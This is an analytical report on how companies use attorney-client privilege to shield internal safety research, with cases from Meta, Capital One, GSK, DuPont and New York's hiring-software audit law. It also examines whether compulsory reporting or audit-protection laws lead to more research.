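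TikTok had not been through a leak like Haugen's, yet its EU assessment omitted the same kind of data as Meta's. Companies have ordinary commercial reasons to keep unflattering numbers private, so the leak probably explains only part of Meta's silence. A better test of the leak's effect would compare how many studies of harm each company started before and after September 2021. The court files are a poor basis for that count because lawyers choose documents that help their case. The school districts' allegations against TikTok, Snap and YouTube are generally less detailed than those against Meta, but that could mean that the three companies behaved better or that they wrote less down.

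## How do companies use lawyers to shield research, and when do courts allow it?

To withhold research in a lawsuit, a company needs attorney-client privilege or work-product protection, and it usually has to change how it runs the research to get either. Meta, for example, could not withhold its sensitive studies just by limiting who could read them.

### Putting a study under a lawyer's control

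Suppose a company wants to know whether its virtual-reality headset makes children feel sick. Normally its own researchers would design the study and send the results to the engineers. If the company wants to keep the study out of court, its law firm may instead hire a researcher under a contract that says the work will help the firm give legal advice. The researcher then reports to the lawyers, who comment on drafts and decide which employees may read the results. The lawyers may ask for the findings by telephone so that there is no written draft. If parents later sue, the company refuses to hand over the report and describes it in a list of withheld documents.

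Tobacco lawyers chose the research themselves in their "special projects," whereas the Meta researchers who testified to the Senate mostly described legal review of work that they had proposed. A company can also have good reasons to involve lawyers. For example, lawyers can't advise on a recall without knowing how dangerous the product is.

*Upjohn* established that privilege does not cover the underlying facts, and sending data to a lawyer doesn't change this. In a 2017 decision included in McGuireWoods' *Attorney-Client Privilege/Work Product Case Summary Database*, a federal court in Illinois ruled that passing insurance claim information through an attorney did not by itself protect it.

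But facts are harder to separate from communications in research than they were in *Upjohn*. Upjohn's subsidiary had paid its bribes before the company's lawyer asked about them, and the tax authorities could question the employees who knew. A survey result exists only because someone ran the survey. If lawyers commission a survey of 10,000 parents and keep the answers to themselves, an opponent can't learn the results by questioning the company's engineers. The opponent must get the data from the lawyers or run a new survey, perhaps years later, when the product has changed.

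### Legal advice mixed with business advice

Most safety research helps a company make both business and legal decisions, and US courts disagree about how to treat research that serves both purposes. For example, a researcher might write to a company lawyer: "A fifth of the children felt sick. Can we still launch, and should we make the sessions shorter?" *Attorney Client Privilege for in House Counsel* (2026), a set of training slides from the law firm Gibson Dunn, describes the tests that different federal appeals courts use.

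In the Seventh Circuit, which includes Illinois, legal advice must be the only purpose of a communication, so privilege would not cover this email. In the Second, Fifth, Sixth and Ninth Circuits, legal advice must be the primary purpose, and a judge would have to decide whether the question about launching mattered more than the one about session length. Under a more generous test, legal advice need only be one of the communication's significant purposes, and the email would probably qualify.

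The company has to prove that privilege applies. Gibson Dunn warns that judges are generally stricter when the lawyer is an employee, because in-house lawyers almost always give business advice too. Some federal judges in California also deny privilege to any communication that the company would have made for business reasons anyway, according to a decision quoted in *In re Uber Technologies, Inc*. That rule could cover a lot of safety research, because a company that makes headsets, for example, needs to know whether they make children sick to design better ones.

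### The Capital One report

In 2020 a federal court in Virginia applied similar reasoning to a technical investigation. Capital One, an American bank, had hired the security firm Mandiant in November 2015 to help if hackers broke into its systems. After a breach in March 2019 exposed the data of 106 million applicants, the bank's outside lawyers brought in Mandiant under a new letter of agreement. As Hutnik explains in *District Court Affirms Need to Turn Over Data Breach Report* (2020), the letter covered the same analysis as the 2015 contract. Customers who sued the bank wanted to read Mandiant's report.

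Capital One claimed work-product protection, but the magistrate judge rejected the claim on 26 May because Mandiant would have written the report even without the prospect of a lawsuit, according to Sidley's *In re Capital One Consumer Data Security Breach Litigation*. Capital One had also shared the report widely, including with its board, four regulators and its accountants, according to Faegre Drinker's *Disclosure Ordered of Data Breach Incident Response Report Prepared for Outside Counsel*. The magistrate said that sharing a report doesn't necessarily forfeit protection, but he took the wide distribution as a sign that the bank had wanted the report mainly for business and regulatory reasons.

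A district judge upheld the order on 25 June. According to National Law Review's *District Court Decides Capital One Forensic Report Dispute*, work-product protection was the only issue before him, so the case did not settle whether attorney-client privilege could ever cover such a report.

The ruling makes it harder for companies to shield ordinary research by adding a lawyer's letter, but it also gives them a reason to make their investigations less useful. A bank that wants protection next time should give the lawyers' investigator a different task from the usual one and show the report to as few people as possible, even though its engineers may need it to fix the weakness.

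### What lawyers' control does to an investigation

The closest evidence on how shielding affects the quality of research comes from cybersecurity. Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023), in *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, studied how lawyers manage the response to a breach and concluded that lawyers intent on confidentiality often damage the long-term security of their clients and of society. The study drew on interviews with companies' security teams, breach lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers and insurance brokers, according to Baker (2022), in *The Cyberlaw Podcast*.

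Much of the damage comes from what people don't write down. Route Fifty's *Lawyers may be limiting threat info sharing* (2022) quotes the finding that lawyers limit and shape the documents that staff and outside consultants produce after a cyberattack. According to FAIR Institute's *Academic Study Uncovers How Legal Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, lawyers also influence the risk assessments companies do before anything goes wrong, so that there is no written record for an opponent to find. Those assessments are the closest equivalent in cybersecurity to testing a product for harm.

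The factors that courts weigh help to explain the lawyers' behaviour. Schwarcz and colleagues list several, including who hired, supervised and paid the security firm, whom else it worked with, what its report contained, and who received a copy. Each of these gives a lawyer a reason to make the work less useful to the client:

- An investigator who already knows the client's network can work faster, but Capital One's existing contract with Mandiant counted against it.
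- A list of recommended repairs helps engineers, but it makes a report look like business advice.
- Engineers who talk to the investigator directly learn more, but the lawyers then have a weaker claim that the work was done for them.

Interviews can reveal common practices but not how many later breaches a fuller report would have prevented. Investigators may also resent lawyers who control their access to clients, although the researchers heard from breach lawyers too. A company that has just lost millions of customers' data can be almost certain it will be sued. Its lawyers probably control that investigation more tightly than they would a routine user survey, so the study may overstate the effect of legal review on ordinary safety research.

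### The four Meta documents

Courts have looked more closely at lawyers' involvement in safety research in a dispute over four Meta documents. The District of Columbia sued Meta under its consumer-protection law in October 2023. Meta handed over the documents during discovery, but took them back in 2025 after the District pointed out that they might contain legal advice. The documents date from 12 November 2022 to 7 July 2023. In all four, employees discussed what Meta's lawyers had told them about research on teenagers. By then, Meta was already facing federal lawsuits over harm to teenagers, so it had a duty to preserve evidence.

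Two judges read the documents privately and described them differently. Several concern a proposed study that Meta called MYST.

| Document | The D.C. judge's description | The federal magistrate's description |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Lawyers advised removing material that showed Meta knew teenagers were developmentally vulnerable, because government investigators could use it | Employees discussed changing the MYST proposal, but in the end the wording stayed |
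| 3 | Lawyers tried to block or redesign research on harm to teenagers' mental health because of the lawsuits | Employees and lawyers discussed redesigning the MYST study, and nobody was told to alter or destroy evidence |
| 4 | Lawyers gave advice on a presentation to executives about harmful content that teenagers saw | Lawyers suggested several edits to the slides, and the slides changed |

Judge Yvonne Williams of the Superior Court of the District of Columbia ruled first, on 23 October 2025, in *District of Columbia v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* She assumed that the documents were privileged, and she rejected the District's arguments that Meta had lost the privilege by describing them poorly in its list or by publicly denying that it buried unwelcome research. But she accepted the District's third argument, that the crime-fraud exception applied.

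In the District, that exception also covers misconduct "fundamentally inconsistent with the basic premises of the adversary system". Williams noted that Meta's lawyers had advised researchers to "remove", "block" and "limit" their work while the company was being sued. She found probable cause to believe that Meta had sought and followed this advice to obscure its liability, and ordered it to produce the documents within seven days.

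Probable cause is a low standard, and Williams wrote in a footnote that she was not deciding whether Meta had acted on its lawyers' advice to commit a crime, fraud or misconduct. She did not find that Meta had destroyed anything. Meta called the discussions routine and said that "no research findings were deleted or destroyed", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Meta Loses Bid to Block Internal Docs on Teen Mental Health* (2025).

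Williams refused to reconsider in January 2026, writing that Meta could not use "sleight of hand" to recharacterise the documents, according to Curley's *Meta Can't Revisit Order Blocking Clawback Of Attorney Docs* (2026). This time she applied the exception for a different reason, holding that the messages, if accurate, were direct evidence of consumer fraud. In *Brief Amici Curiae of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States* (2026), filed in support of Meta, two business groups, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and NetChoice, object that she never explained how private advice about a study had helped Meta to mislead the public, and that she refused to consider sworn statements from Meta's employees.

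A week after that refusal, on 12 January, the federal magistrate judge in California, Peter Kang, reached the opposite result on the same documents. He agreed that privilege does not protect a lawyer's advice to destroy evidence or alter it irreversibly. But Meta had kept versions of the MYST papers and the slides from before and after the advice, so the plaintiffs could see what had changed. He concluded that Meta had destroyed nothing and made no "irreversible or unreviewable alteration of evidence" (quoted in Berman, 2026, *An Attorney-Client Communication Advising Spoliation is Not Privileged*).

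*Meta didn't engage in evidence destruction in social media case* (Yuan, 2026) reports that Kang ruled Meta could keep the messages confidential only if it produced every version of the documents. If Meta failed to do so, or the earlier versions turned out not to exist, the plaintiffs could ask again. They asked again about the slides, and on 18 May Kang again refused to apply the exception, according to the Daily Journal.

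Kang said he disagreed with Williams partly because he had to follow federal precedent in the Ninth Circuit, where courts have required proof that the exception more likely than not applies. That is a higher standard than probable cause. Kang had also considered the employees' sworn statements. He focused on whether evidence had been lost, while Williams thought weakening research during a lawsuit could be misconduct even if the original survived.

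On 15 January a state court in Los Angeles handling similar lawsuits against Meta also refused to apply the exception. It held that privilege covers a lawyer's advice about the direction of future research, how to characterise it and whether to publish it, as long as the company does not destroy evidence or conceal it in the lawsuit. According to the court, as quoted by U.S. Chamber of Commerce and NetChoice, opponents may tell a jury that Meta changed the direction of a study or never published it, but they may not use the lawyers' messages to show why. That could matter a good deal in a claim for punitive damages.

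Meta then asked the District of Columbia Court of Appeals for a writ of mandamus, an exceptional order that would have forced Williams to cancel her rulings. The judges refused on 16 July. According to MLex's *DC Court of Appeals denies Meta petition to keep documents confidential* (2026), they would have stepped in only if the record had "clearly and indisputably foreclosed" the conclusion that Meta used its lawyers' advice to further a fraud. The refusal left Williams's orders in place but did not endorse her reasoning. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) likewise describes the decision as a finding that she had made no clear and indisputable error.

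### The slides at trial

The federal case went to trial in August 2026 before Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who had criticised Apple's use of privilege in a 2025 ruling against the company. She wrote that "adding a lawyer's name to a document does not create a privilege", according to Bloomberg Government's *Apple Ruling Raises Business Fear of Legal Privileges Eroding*. Some lawyers for technology companies called that view impractical because their work mixes legal and business advice so closely.

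On 21 August Judge Gonzalez Rogers considered whether Jason Sattizahn could testify that Meta's lawyers had pressed him to change his findings. Daily Journal's *Meta judge draws line between legal, business advice in privilege fight* (2026) quotes her view that a lawyer's comments on ongoing research are business advice, and so "not protected". The Los Angeles court had held that privilege covers advice on the direction of research. Gonzalez Rogers said California courts use a different standard from federal courts, which in her circuit look for a communication's primary purpose.

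She said she would rule on each communication separately rather than strip Meta of privilege altogether, and she protected one document that contained only a lawyer's legal opinion. She also said that if a lawyer tells a researcher to change report "A" and the company publishes a revised version, "A1", the lawyer's message may stay privileged, but the researcher can still testify about what "A" contained.

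Four days later, she overruled Kang on a 7 July 2023 chat among Instagram employees, which matches the fourth disputed document in date and subject. According to MLex (2026), she held that Meta had improperly redacted business advice, so she did not need to find crime or fraud. The states saw the whole chat for the first time that day and showed it to the jury.

The employees were preparing slides for Adam Mosseri and Instagram's head of product. The slides included data showing that teenagers saw content about bullying, suicide, hate and nudity about 1.5 times as often as adults did, and content about eating disorders 2.5 times as often. At least six lawyers helped edit the slides. They removed these figures from part of the presentation and changed a statement that teenagers and parents were "worried" about social media to one that they "care deeply" about it. One employee copied out an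 in-house lawyer's instruction to make sure nothing in the slides created "litigation exposure risk" for the two executives. Another wrote that the purpose was to avoid "more facebook files", meaning the newspaper stories based on Frances Haugen's leak.

That remark is some of the most direct evidence that the leak led Meta to soften its research, though it is one employee's explanation rather than a lawyer's. The copied instruction is stronger evidence of motive, but it concerns lawsuits rather than leaks.

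Meta's witnesses said the edits had done little harm. Francesco Fogu, Instagram's director of product design, testified that his team made sure anything the lawyers removed from the start of the presentation appeared later in it. He told one of Meta's lawyers that the 1.5 figure appeared on another slide, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post (2026). He also said the meeting led Instagram to create Teen Accounts, a set of protections launched in 2024. Mosseri said he hadn't known about the exchange, but that it "makes sense" for employees to check that a presentation is accurate, Michigan Public (2026) reported.

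If Fogu is right, Mosseri did see the main figure, and the case is a poor example of lawyers keeping an executive ignorant. But accuracy doesn't explain all of the edits, since a figure accurate enough for a later slide is also accurate enough for an earlier one. Fogu himself had worried in the chat that the changes "could change the outcome of the discussions".

The privilege claim also gave Meta time, even though it eventually failed. The chat appeared in court more than three years after it took place, and other juries had already decided cases against Meta without seeing it. Meta settled with the states the day after the chat appeared in court, although the large possible penalties were already a reason to settle.

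Gonzalez Rogers later ordered Meta to review its privilege claims on another 300 documents. The plaintiffs' lawyers had complained of a "culture of privilege abuse" and cited Instagram hats embroidered with "a/c priv", short for attorney-client privilege, according to Law360's *Meta Celebrates 'Abuse' Of Atty-Client Privilege, Judge Told*.

### Is advice about litigation risk routine?

In their brief to the D.C. appeals court, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and NetChoice argue that Williams treated an ordinary part of a company lawyer's job as misconduct. Lawyers routinely warn employees that an opponent may one day read what they write, and point out where a draft presents one person's speculation as the company's conclusion or uses a legal term such as "negligence" loosely. The brief cites a guide for company lawyers titled *Ten Steps to Avoid Creating the Internal Document from Hell*. All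 such advice can make a company's liability harder to prove, so little of it would stay privileged if "obfuscating" liability were enough to remove privilege.

The groups also argue that companies need to know in advance which conversations will stay private. They quote the U.S. Supreme Court's *Upjohn* opinion, which says that an uncertain privilege "is little better than no privilege at all". They say a company that can't rely on confidentiality may stop asking its lawyers for advice and censor itself. This is plausible, but the brief includes no data on how often it happens. The Meta rulings have made the law less predictable, since privilege for the same advice can now depend on which court hears the case.

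The argument for privilege is strongest for advice about wording. If a study found only a correlation, a lawyer who stops a researcher from writing that an app "causes" depression makes the report more accurate. The argument is weaker for advice about what to study. In *Upjohn*, the Supreme Court justified privilege partly on the ground that it helps companies obey the law, and a company doesn't need to drop a question about teenagers' mental health to do that.

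The California courts' focus on destroyed evidence also leads them to overlook much of what such advice can do. Kang could protect the plaintiffs by ordering Meta to produce the earlier slides, because the data already existed. If lawyers persuade a company to redesign a study before it begins, the plaintiffs can compare the two plans, but they can't learn from either what the original study would have found. If a lawyer suggests dropping a question before anyone has written it down, there may be no earlier plan to compare.

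## When has compulsory reporting led to more or better research?

Lawyers can keep some studies out of court, but a law can require companies to report their findings directly to a regulator or the public. Such a law only covers studies that companies have run, and in Polinsky and Shavell's model it discourages testing unless the government also decides which tests companies must run. Laws on medicines, tobacco, chemicals and hiring software differ on whether they require companies to do the studies.

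| Product | Does the law require a study? | What happens to a company that runs none? |
|---|---|---|
| New medicine | Yes | It can't sell the medicine |
| Medicine already approved | Usually not | Usually nothing |
| New US tobacco product, since 2009 | Usually | It can't sell the product |
| US industrial chemical already on sale | Only if the EPA demands one, which is rare | Usually nothing |
| Hiring software in New York City | Yes, if the employer uses it in certain ways | A possible fine |

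### Paxil and the first trial registers

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves a medicine only after reviewing clinical trials, so a drug maker can't avoid unwelcome findings by skipping research. The agency recommends three to five controlled trials for a new antidepressant, according to Oostrom's *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (2024). Drug makers can still influence which results doctors see.

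In June 2004 Eliot Spitzer, New York's attorney general, sued GlaxoSmithKline (GSK), the maker of the antidepressant Paxil, for fraud. According to CMAJ (2004), a Canadian medical journal, he alleged that GSK had publicised its favourable trials in children and concealed others, including some that linked the drug to suicidal behaviour. A GSK spokeswoman told CBS News that the company had already released the data through posters, letters to doctors and meetings. The law firm Reed Smith's *Food and Drug Journal* (2005) adds that GSK had given the FDA the results of all its trials in children.

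If that is right, the regulator had the evidence, and the problem was that doctors and parents could not easily find it. Joanna Le Noury and colleagues later reanalysed the raw data from one of the trials and found that Paxil worked no better than a placebo on any outcome the original researchers had specified in advance.

GSK settled within three months. It paid $2.5 million and agreed to keep a public online register for ten years, covering its trials from 27 December 2000 onwards. The summaries on the register had to include side effects, changes of method and trials that ended early. GSK began by posting the results of 65 trials of its diabetes drug Avandia, according to KFF Health News' *GlaxoSmithKline To Begin Posting Clinical Trial Results Online Today*.

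The settlement bound only one company, but an international committee of medical journal editors soon set a rule that affected other companies too. For trials starting from July 2005, the committee's journals would publish results only if the researchers had registered the trial before enrolling any patients. A company that wants a published trial to show to doctors therefore has to announce the trial before knowing its results.

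The 2007 US law requires sponsors to register a covered trial within 21 days of enrolling the first participant and to report its results, generally within a year of the trial's main completion date. Enforcement has been weak. By 2020, according to estimates that Oostrom cites, fewer than half of covered trials complied, and the government had never fined anyone.

### What changed after registration

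*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI), a US government body. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published later.

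Registration could cause such a fall by stopping researchers from choosing their main outcome after seeing the data. Suppose a useless drug has a 2.5% chance of looking beneficial on any one outcome. Researchers who measure ten unrelated outcomes have a 22% chance of at least one apparent success, which they can then present as their main finding. If they have to name one outcome in advance, the chance stays at 2.5%. In 12 of the 25 later trials, researchers found a significant benefit on a heart-related outcome other than the main one, so without registration the later trials might have looked almost as successful as the earlier ones.

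But all of the later trials had registered in advance and none of the earlier ones had, so anything else that changed around 2000 could have produced the same pattern. Kaplan and Irvin rule out one alternative, that later trials compared new treatments with effective existing drugs instead of placebos, because about 60% of the trials in each period used a placebo.

A change in the outcomes measured doesn't explain the fall either. Many early trials measured blood pressure, weight or the narrowing of arteries, while most later ones counted deaths, heart attacks and similar events, which are harder for a drug to affect. But among the trials that counted such events, 7 of the 14 early ones found a benefit, compared with 1 of the 21 later ones, on a rough count from Kaplan and Irvin's lists.

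A shortage of good new drugs is harder to dismiss, because approvals of new heart medicines have declined since about 1998. Disappointing results are also common in very large trials. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* examined 120 of them, and only 33 showed a significant benefit on the main outcome.

The fall is weak evidence about laws that force companies to disclose. A government institute paid for these trials, although most of the later ones also received industry money or free drugs. Thirteen of the 25 later trials appeared before 2005, so neither the journals' rule nor the 2007 law could have affected them.

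Oostrom's study deals more directly with companies' incentives. It compares trials that tested the same psychiatric drugs but had different funders. For example, Wyeth funded 14 trials comparing its antidepressant Effexor with Eli Lilly's Prozac. Effexor did better in 12 of them, but in only one of three trials with other funding. Across the whole sample, a drug appeared 49% more effective when its own manufacturer funded the trial.

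Unpublished trials seem to account for much of the difference. Trials in which the sponsor's drug did badly were less likely to be published, and this pattern was much weaker for drugs whose makers had no part in the trial. Oostrom also looked up 163 antidepressant trials registered between 2006 and 2010 and found results for only 23% of them, which suggests that companies and academics ran about four trials for every one that readers could see. If the missing trials resembled the unpublished ones Oostrom found, including them would remove about 90% of the sponsor's advantage. This rough estimate has a wide margin of error.

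The sponsor's advantage shrank after 2005 and was smaller in registered trials than in unregistered ones. A general shortage of good drugs can't easily explain this, because Oostrom compares funders on the same pairs of drugs. But the journals' rule, the 2007 law and a wider change in attitudes to openness came within a few years of each other, so the study can't separate their effects.

Both studies concern the honesty of the published record, and neither counts the trials that companies decided not to run. Most of the trials in Oostrom's sample took place after the drugs had won approval, when companies are usually free to stop testing. They still have a strong reason to continue, because their sales representatives use published trials to promote drugs to doctors. But registration makes it harder to hide a trial in which a rival's drug does better, so it could lead companies to avoid comparisons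 they expect to lose. Counting such comparisons before and after 2005 would show whether this happened.

### Tobacco after 2009

The Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act of 2009 requires tobacco companies to give the FDA their documents on the health effects of their products. It also generally bars them from selling a new product without evidence that satisfies the agency.

The duty to hand over documents would not by itself have stopped R.J. Reynolds from closing its animal laboratory in 1970, and if anything would have given the company another reason to close it. The rule on new products works differently, because a company cannot sell a new product without research. Any growth in tobacco companies' research since 2009 would therefore be better evidence for making sales depend on studies than for compulsory reporting.

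The rule has a large gap because brands that were on the market in February 2007 can stay there without such evidence. Companies have the most reason not to study these products. For new products, the company still designs the studies and chooses the scientists. Oostrom's findings on medicines give reviewers a reason to ask how many studies an applicant ran, as well as what the submitted ones found.

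### Chemicals that nobody had to test

US chemical law has long had a strict duty to report but a weak duty to test. The EPA needed some evidence of risk before it could order a test, and by 2006 it had required tests on fewer than 200 of the 62,000 chemicals that were on the market when its reviews began, according to *Chemical Regulation*, by Stephenson (2006) of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. In 2009 the GAO reported that companies introduced about 700 new chemicals a year and generally did not voluntarily test them for toxicity.

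These figures show that a duty to report can exist for decades without producing much testing. Nobody knows how much testing companies would have done without the duty, so we can't conclude from the figures that it reduced testing.

DuPont's handling of PFOA shows that companies may also keep quiet about the studies they do run. DuPont had used PFOA, also called C8, since 1951 to make products related to Teflon, its non-stick coating, at a plant in West Virginia. The agency's memo on the case, which EPA (2013) posted online, describes what happened to the company's research:

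- In 1981 DuPont obtained results showing that PFOA passed from pregnant workers to their fetuses. It did not report them.
- From 1987 it knew that PFOA in drinking water near the plant exceeded its own safety guideline.
- In 1997 the EPA asked for "known toxicological information" about PFOA, and DuPont replied without mentioning the 1981 results.
- In March 2001 Robert Bilott, a lawyer suing DuPont over the contaminated water, sent the EPA documents he had obtained in the lawsuit, including the 1981 results.

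DuPont argued that the 1981 results only confirmed animal data it had already submitted. The EPA disagreed because it had no earlier human evidence that PFOA reached the fetus.

*The Devil they Knew*, a study of internal documents, found that DuPont and 3M had learned by 1970 that C8 was "highly toxic" when inhaled, so strategic ignorance describes this case poorly.

By 1981 DuPont had decided to keep women of childbearing age away from a forever chemical used at its plant. The company did the research it needed to manage the plant without an order from the EPA, but it did not go much further. *Pediatric effects of forever chemicals may last for a long time*, a medical review, describes as remarkable how little these early warnings prompted the companies to study the risks in depth.

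The EPA calculated that the 1981 violation alone could in theory bring a penalty of $183.8 million if it charged DuPont for every day until Bilott's letter arrived. In December 2005 it settled that violation and seven others for $10.25 million, then its largest administrative penalty, according to EPA (2005). The whole penalty comes to about $1,400 for each day of the nearly 20 years that DuPont withheld the 1981 results.

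The agency accepted so much less because it might have lost in court. A judge who thought the 1981 results less important could have cut the maximum for that violation to $6.1 million, and one who counted only the last five years could have cut it to $16.6 million. The terms of an earlier amnesty for late reports also weakened the claim about drinking water.

In the settlement, DuPont agreed to spend another $6.25 million on environmental projects, including $5 million on research into whether nine of its products break down into PFOA. The settlement therefore led to a new study, which the reporting duty had not done.

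### Test orders since 2016

In 2016 Congress gave the EPA the power to order tests of chemicals already on sale. The agency issued its first order in 2020, according to Bloomberg Law's *Three Lawsuits Aim to Shape EPA’s Use of Chemical Test Orders* (2022). EPA's *List of Chemicals Subject to Section 4 Test Orders* names 15 chemicals.

The orders have produced some research. For Pigment Violet 29, a colouring used in car paint, the EPA received studies of how well the pigment dissolves and how much dust workers breathe in. For two flame retardants, the agency accepted existing information in place of some of the tests it had ordered, so a demand for new tests can also bring out older data.

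The law firm Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid-Year Update* (2026) reports that the EPA had issued no test order since October 2024. The firm expects none until the agency has reviewed existing health studies on certain chemicals, and companies now have until May 2027 to submit those studies. Companies have also challenged orders in court, and a 2024 ruling set out how much evidence the EPA needs to justify one. In Bergeson & Campbell's *B&C® Consortia Management Comments Quoted in Inside EPA Article* (2026), a firm that manages joint testing for manufacturers says the agency underestimates the burden of complying.

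### New York's audits of hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144 requires a study, but employers largely decide for themselves whether the law applies to them. Since July 2023, it has barred them from using an "automated employment decision tool" unless an independent auditor checks it for bias every year, according to *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection. Employers must also post a summary of the results online and notify candidates.

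The audit compares how often the software advances candidates from different groups. If it advances 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, the women's impact ratio is 0.3 divided by 0.5, or 0.6. US regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.6 and still comply.

In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for audits, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The students and researchers found audits from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13.

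The law's definition of covered software helps explain the low numbers. Software counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a person's judgement. Suppose two companies score applicants with the same program. One rejects everyone who scores below 60, while the other gives the score the same weight as an interview. Only the first needs an audit, and applicants can't tell which kind of company they are applying to.

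Fisher Phillips, a law firm that represents employers, says the law doesn't apply to companies where human managers play the predominant role in decisions. Of the 26 employers that answered Wright and colleagues' follow-up questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Wright and colleagues therefore don't treat a missing audit as a violation. They use the term "null compliance" for cases where outsiders can't tell whether an employer has broken the law or is exempt.

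In related interviews, several auditors said that employers had paid for audits of software the law covered and then declined to post them. The auditors also thought that many tools on the market, perhaps most, would have ratios below 0.8, but only 9 of the 386 ratios in the published audits were that low.

Publishing a bad ratio could supply evidence for a discrimination lawsuit against the employer. Such a lawsuit can cost much more than the fine for breaking the city's law, which is at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, for one continuing violation. A lawyer might therefore reasonably conclude that breaking the law carries less financial risk than publishing the ratio.

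Wright and colleagues searched only a few months after the law took effect, and their sample leaned towards employers that hire Cornell University graduates. A longer search, described in *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), found a similar shortage. By November 2024 it had turned up 116 audits, which covered about 2% of the Fortune 500 list of the largest US companies. More than 98% of Fortune 500 companies use software to track applicants, according to an industry report, although the law does not cover all of that software.

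The audits that did appear were often poor. Many lacked data on applicants' race or sex, and Gerchick and colleagues show that tools which seemed to pass the 0.8 test could have failed it if the audits had included the missing applicants. Some auditors also combined data in ways that readers couldn't follow, or used measures that didn't match how employers used the software.

New York City did little to check whether companies complied with its AI hiring law. In December 2025 the state comptroller, New York's chief auditor, called the city's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). City officials had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations in the same audits. When the staff called the city's helpline to complain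 about hiring software, 75% of their calls went to the wrong place.

The department has agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations, so enforcement may improve. The law firm DLA Piper suggests that employers prepare by having outside lawyers carry out a "privileged review" of their existing audits. That could help employers correct mistakes and also keep the lawyers' findings out of court.

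### Who has to act first?

Who loses when there is no study matters more than whether a statute says "must." A drug maker can't sell a new medicine without trials that persuade the FDA. Under the chemical law, a product already on sale can stay there without a new test until the EPA justifies requiring one. In New York, an employer can keep using its software until the city shows that the law covers it. In the last two cases, officials need information that the companies hold, so a duty to report what a company already knows can't replace a duty to investigate.

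Companies run optional studies when the results are useful to them, and those studies tend to answer the company's own questions. DuPont studied its workers to find out whom to keep away from PFOA. Drug makers run trials after their drugs are approved, as Wyeth did to show doctors that Effexor beat Prozac.

A required study can also lead a company to stop using the product. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it used hiring software elsewhere but had stopped using it for New York jobs because of the law. The city got no audit from that employer, but applicants in New York were better off if the software was biased.

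## Do legal protections for self-study make companies look harder?

A government that doesn't know which studies to order can instead make it legally safer for companies to run their own. Coors, the American brewer, reviewed its operations in Golden, Colorado, and discovered that spilled beer was releasing illegal amounts of ethanol. State officials used the company's disclosure to seek more than $1 million in fines, although they would never have known of the violations without it. Other companies could easily conclude that they were better off not looking for violations.

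By 1998 more than 20 American states had passed laws to protect environmental audits, in which a company checks whether its plants obey pollution rules. An audit is narrower than most internal safety research, because an auditor checks a list of rules, while a researcher may not know which harm to look for. But both can produce evidence against the company that pays for them, so the audit laws are a partial test of whether legal protection makes companies look harder for problems.

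### Secrecy, lighter penalties and amnesties

Some state laws make environmental audit reports privileged, which typically keeps them from regulators and the public and bars their use in court. Others grant companies immunity from fines for violations that they find in an audit and then report. Stoner and Miller (1999), who both worked at the EPA, explain in *National Conference of State Legislatures Study Finds That State Environmental Audit Laws* that the agency opposed such laws because it thought they kept environmental information from the public and made it harder for states to enforce the law.

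The EPA's own Audit Policy, issued in December 1995, offered companies lighter penalties without granting them secrecy. If a company found a violation through a voluntary audit, reported it promptly and corrected it within 60 days, the agency would waive the part of the fine that reflected the seriousness of the offence. It could still collect whatever the company had saved by breaking the rule. For example, if a plant saved $50,000 by putting off a repair and would normally owe another $150,000 for the seriousness of the offence, it would pay only the $50,000. The EPA gave no relief for repeat violations, or for those that caused actual harm or might pose an imminent and substantial danger.

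An amnesty reduces penalties for a fixed period. It mainly gets companies to disclose information they already have. In 1991, for example, the EPA used one to collect overdue reports on chemicals.

### When is a lighter penalty worth taking?

*Does Self-Policing Help the Environment?* (Stafford, 2005) sets out a simple model of a plant's choice, illustrated here with invented numbers. Suppose a plant that neglects the rules has a 50% chance of breaking one, and inspectors have a 30% chance of catching the violation. The fine is $200,000, so neglect costs the plant 0.5 × 0.3 × $200,000, or $30,000 on average. An audit costs $10,000, and a violation that the plant reports itself costs $20,000. Auditing and reporting therefore costs $10,000 + 0.5 × $20,000, or $20,000 on average, so the plant chooses it over neglect.

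A promise of leniency gives a company little reason to audit itself if it doesn't expect to be caught. If the chance of being caught falls to 5%, neglect costs the plant only $5,000 on average, so it won't pay $10,000 for an audit even if the state promises to waive the whole fine.

In the model, leniency can also reward neglect. Suppose the plant could have avoided any violation by spending $25,000 on equipment and training. Without the policy, it would spend the money, because neglect costs $30,000. With the policy, neglecting the rules, then auditing and confessing, costs $5,000 less than preventing the violation. The EPA meant to remove this temptation by demanding the money a company had saved.

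### Did protected plants run more audits?

In 1998 the National Conference of State Legislatures published a survey of environmental managers at 988 factories in 35 states. Stoner and Miller report the results.

| | States with a privilege and immunity law | States with an audit policy | States with neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plants that ran audits four years earlier | 74% | 76% | 73% |
| Plants that ran audits at the time of the survey | 78% | 82% | 80% |
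| Auditing plants that had ever disclosed a violation found in an audit | 28% | 29% | 29% |

Auditing grew by four percentage points in states with a protective law and by seven in states with neither a law nor a policy, a difference that could be due to chance. Among managers who knew their state had a law, 62% said it had made no difference to their audits and another 27% said the difference was minor.

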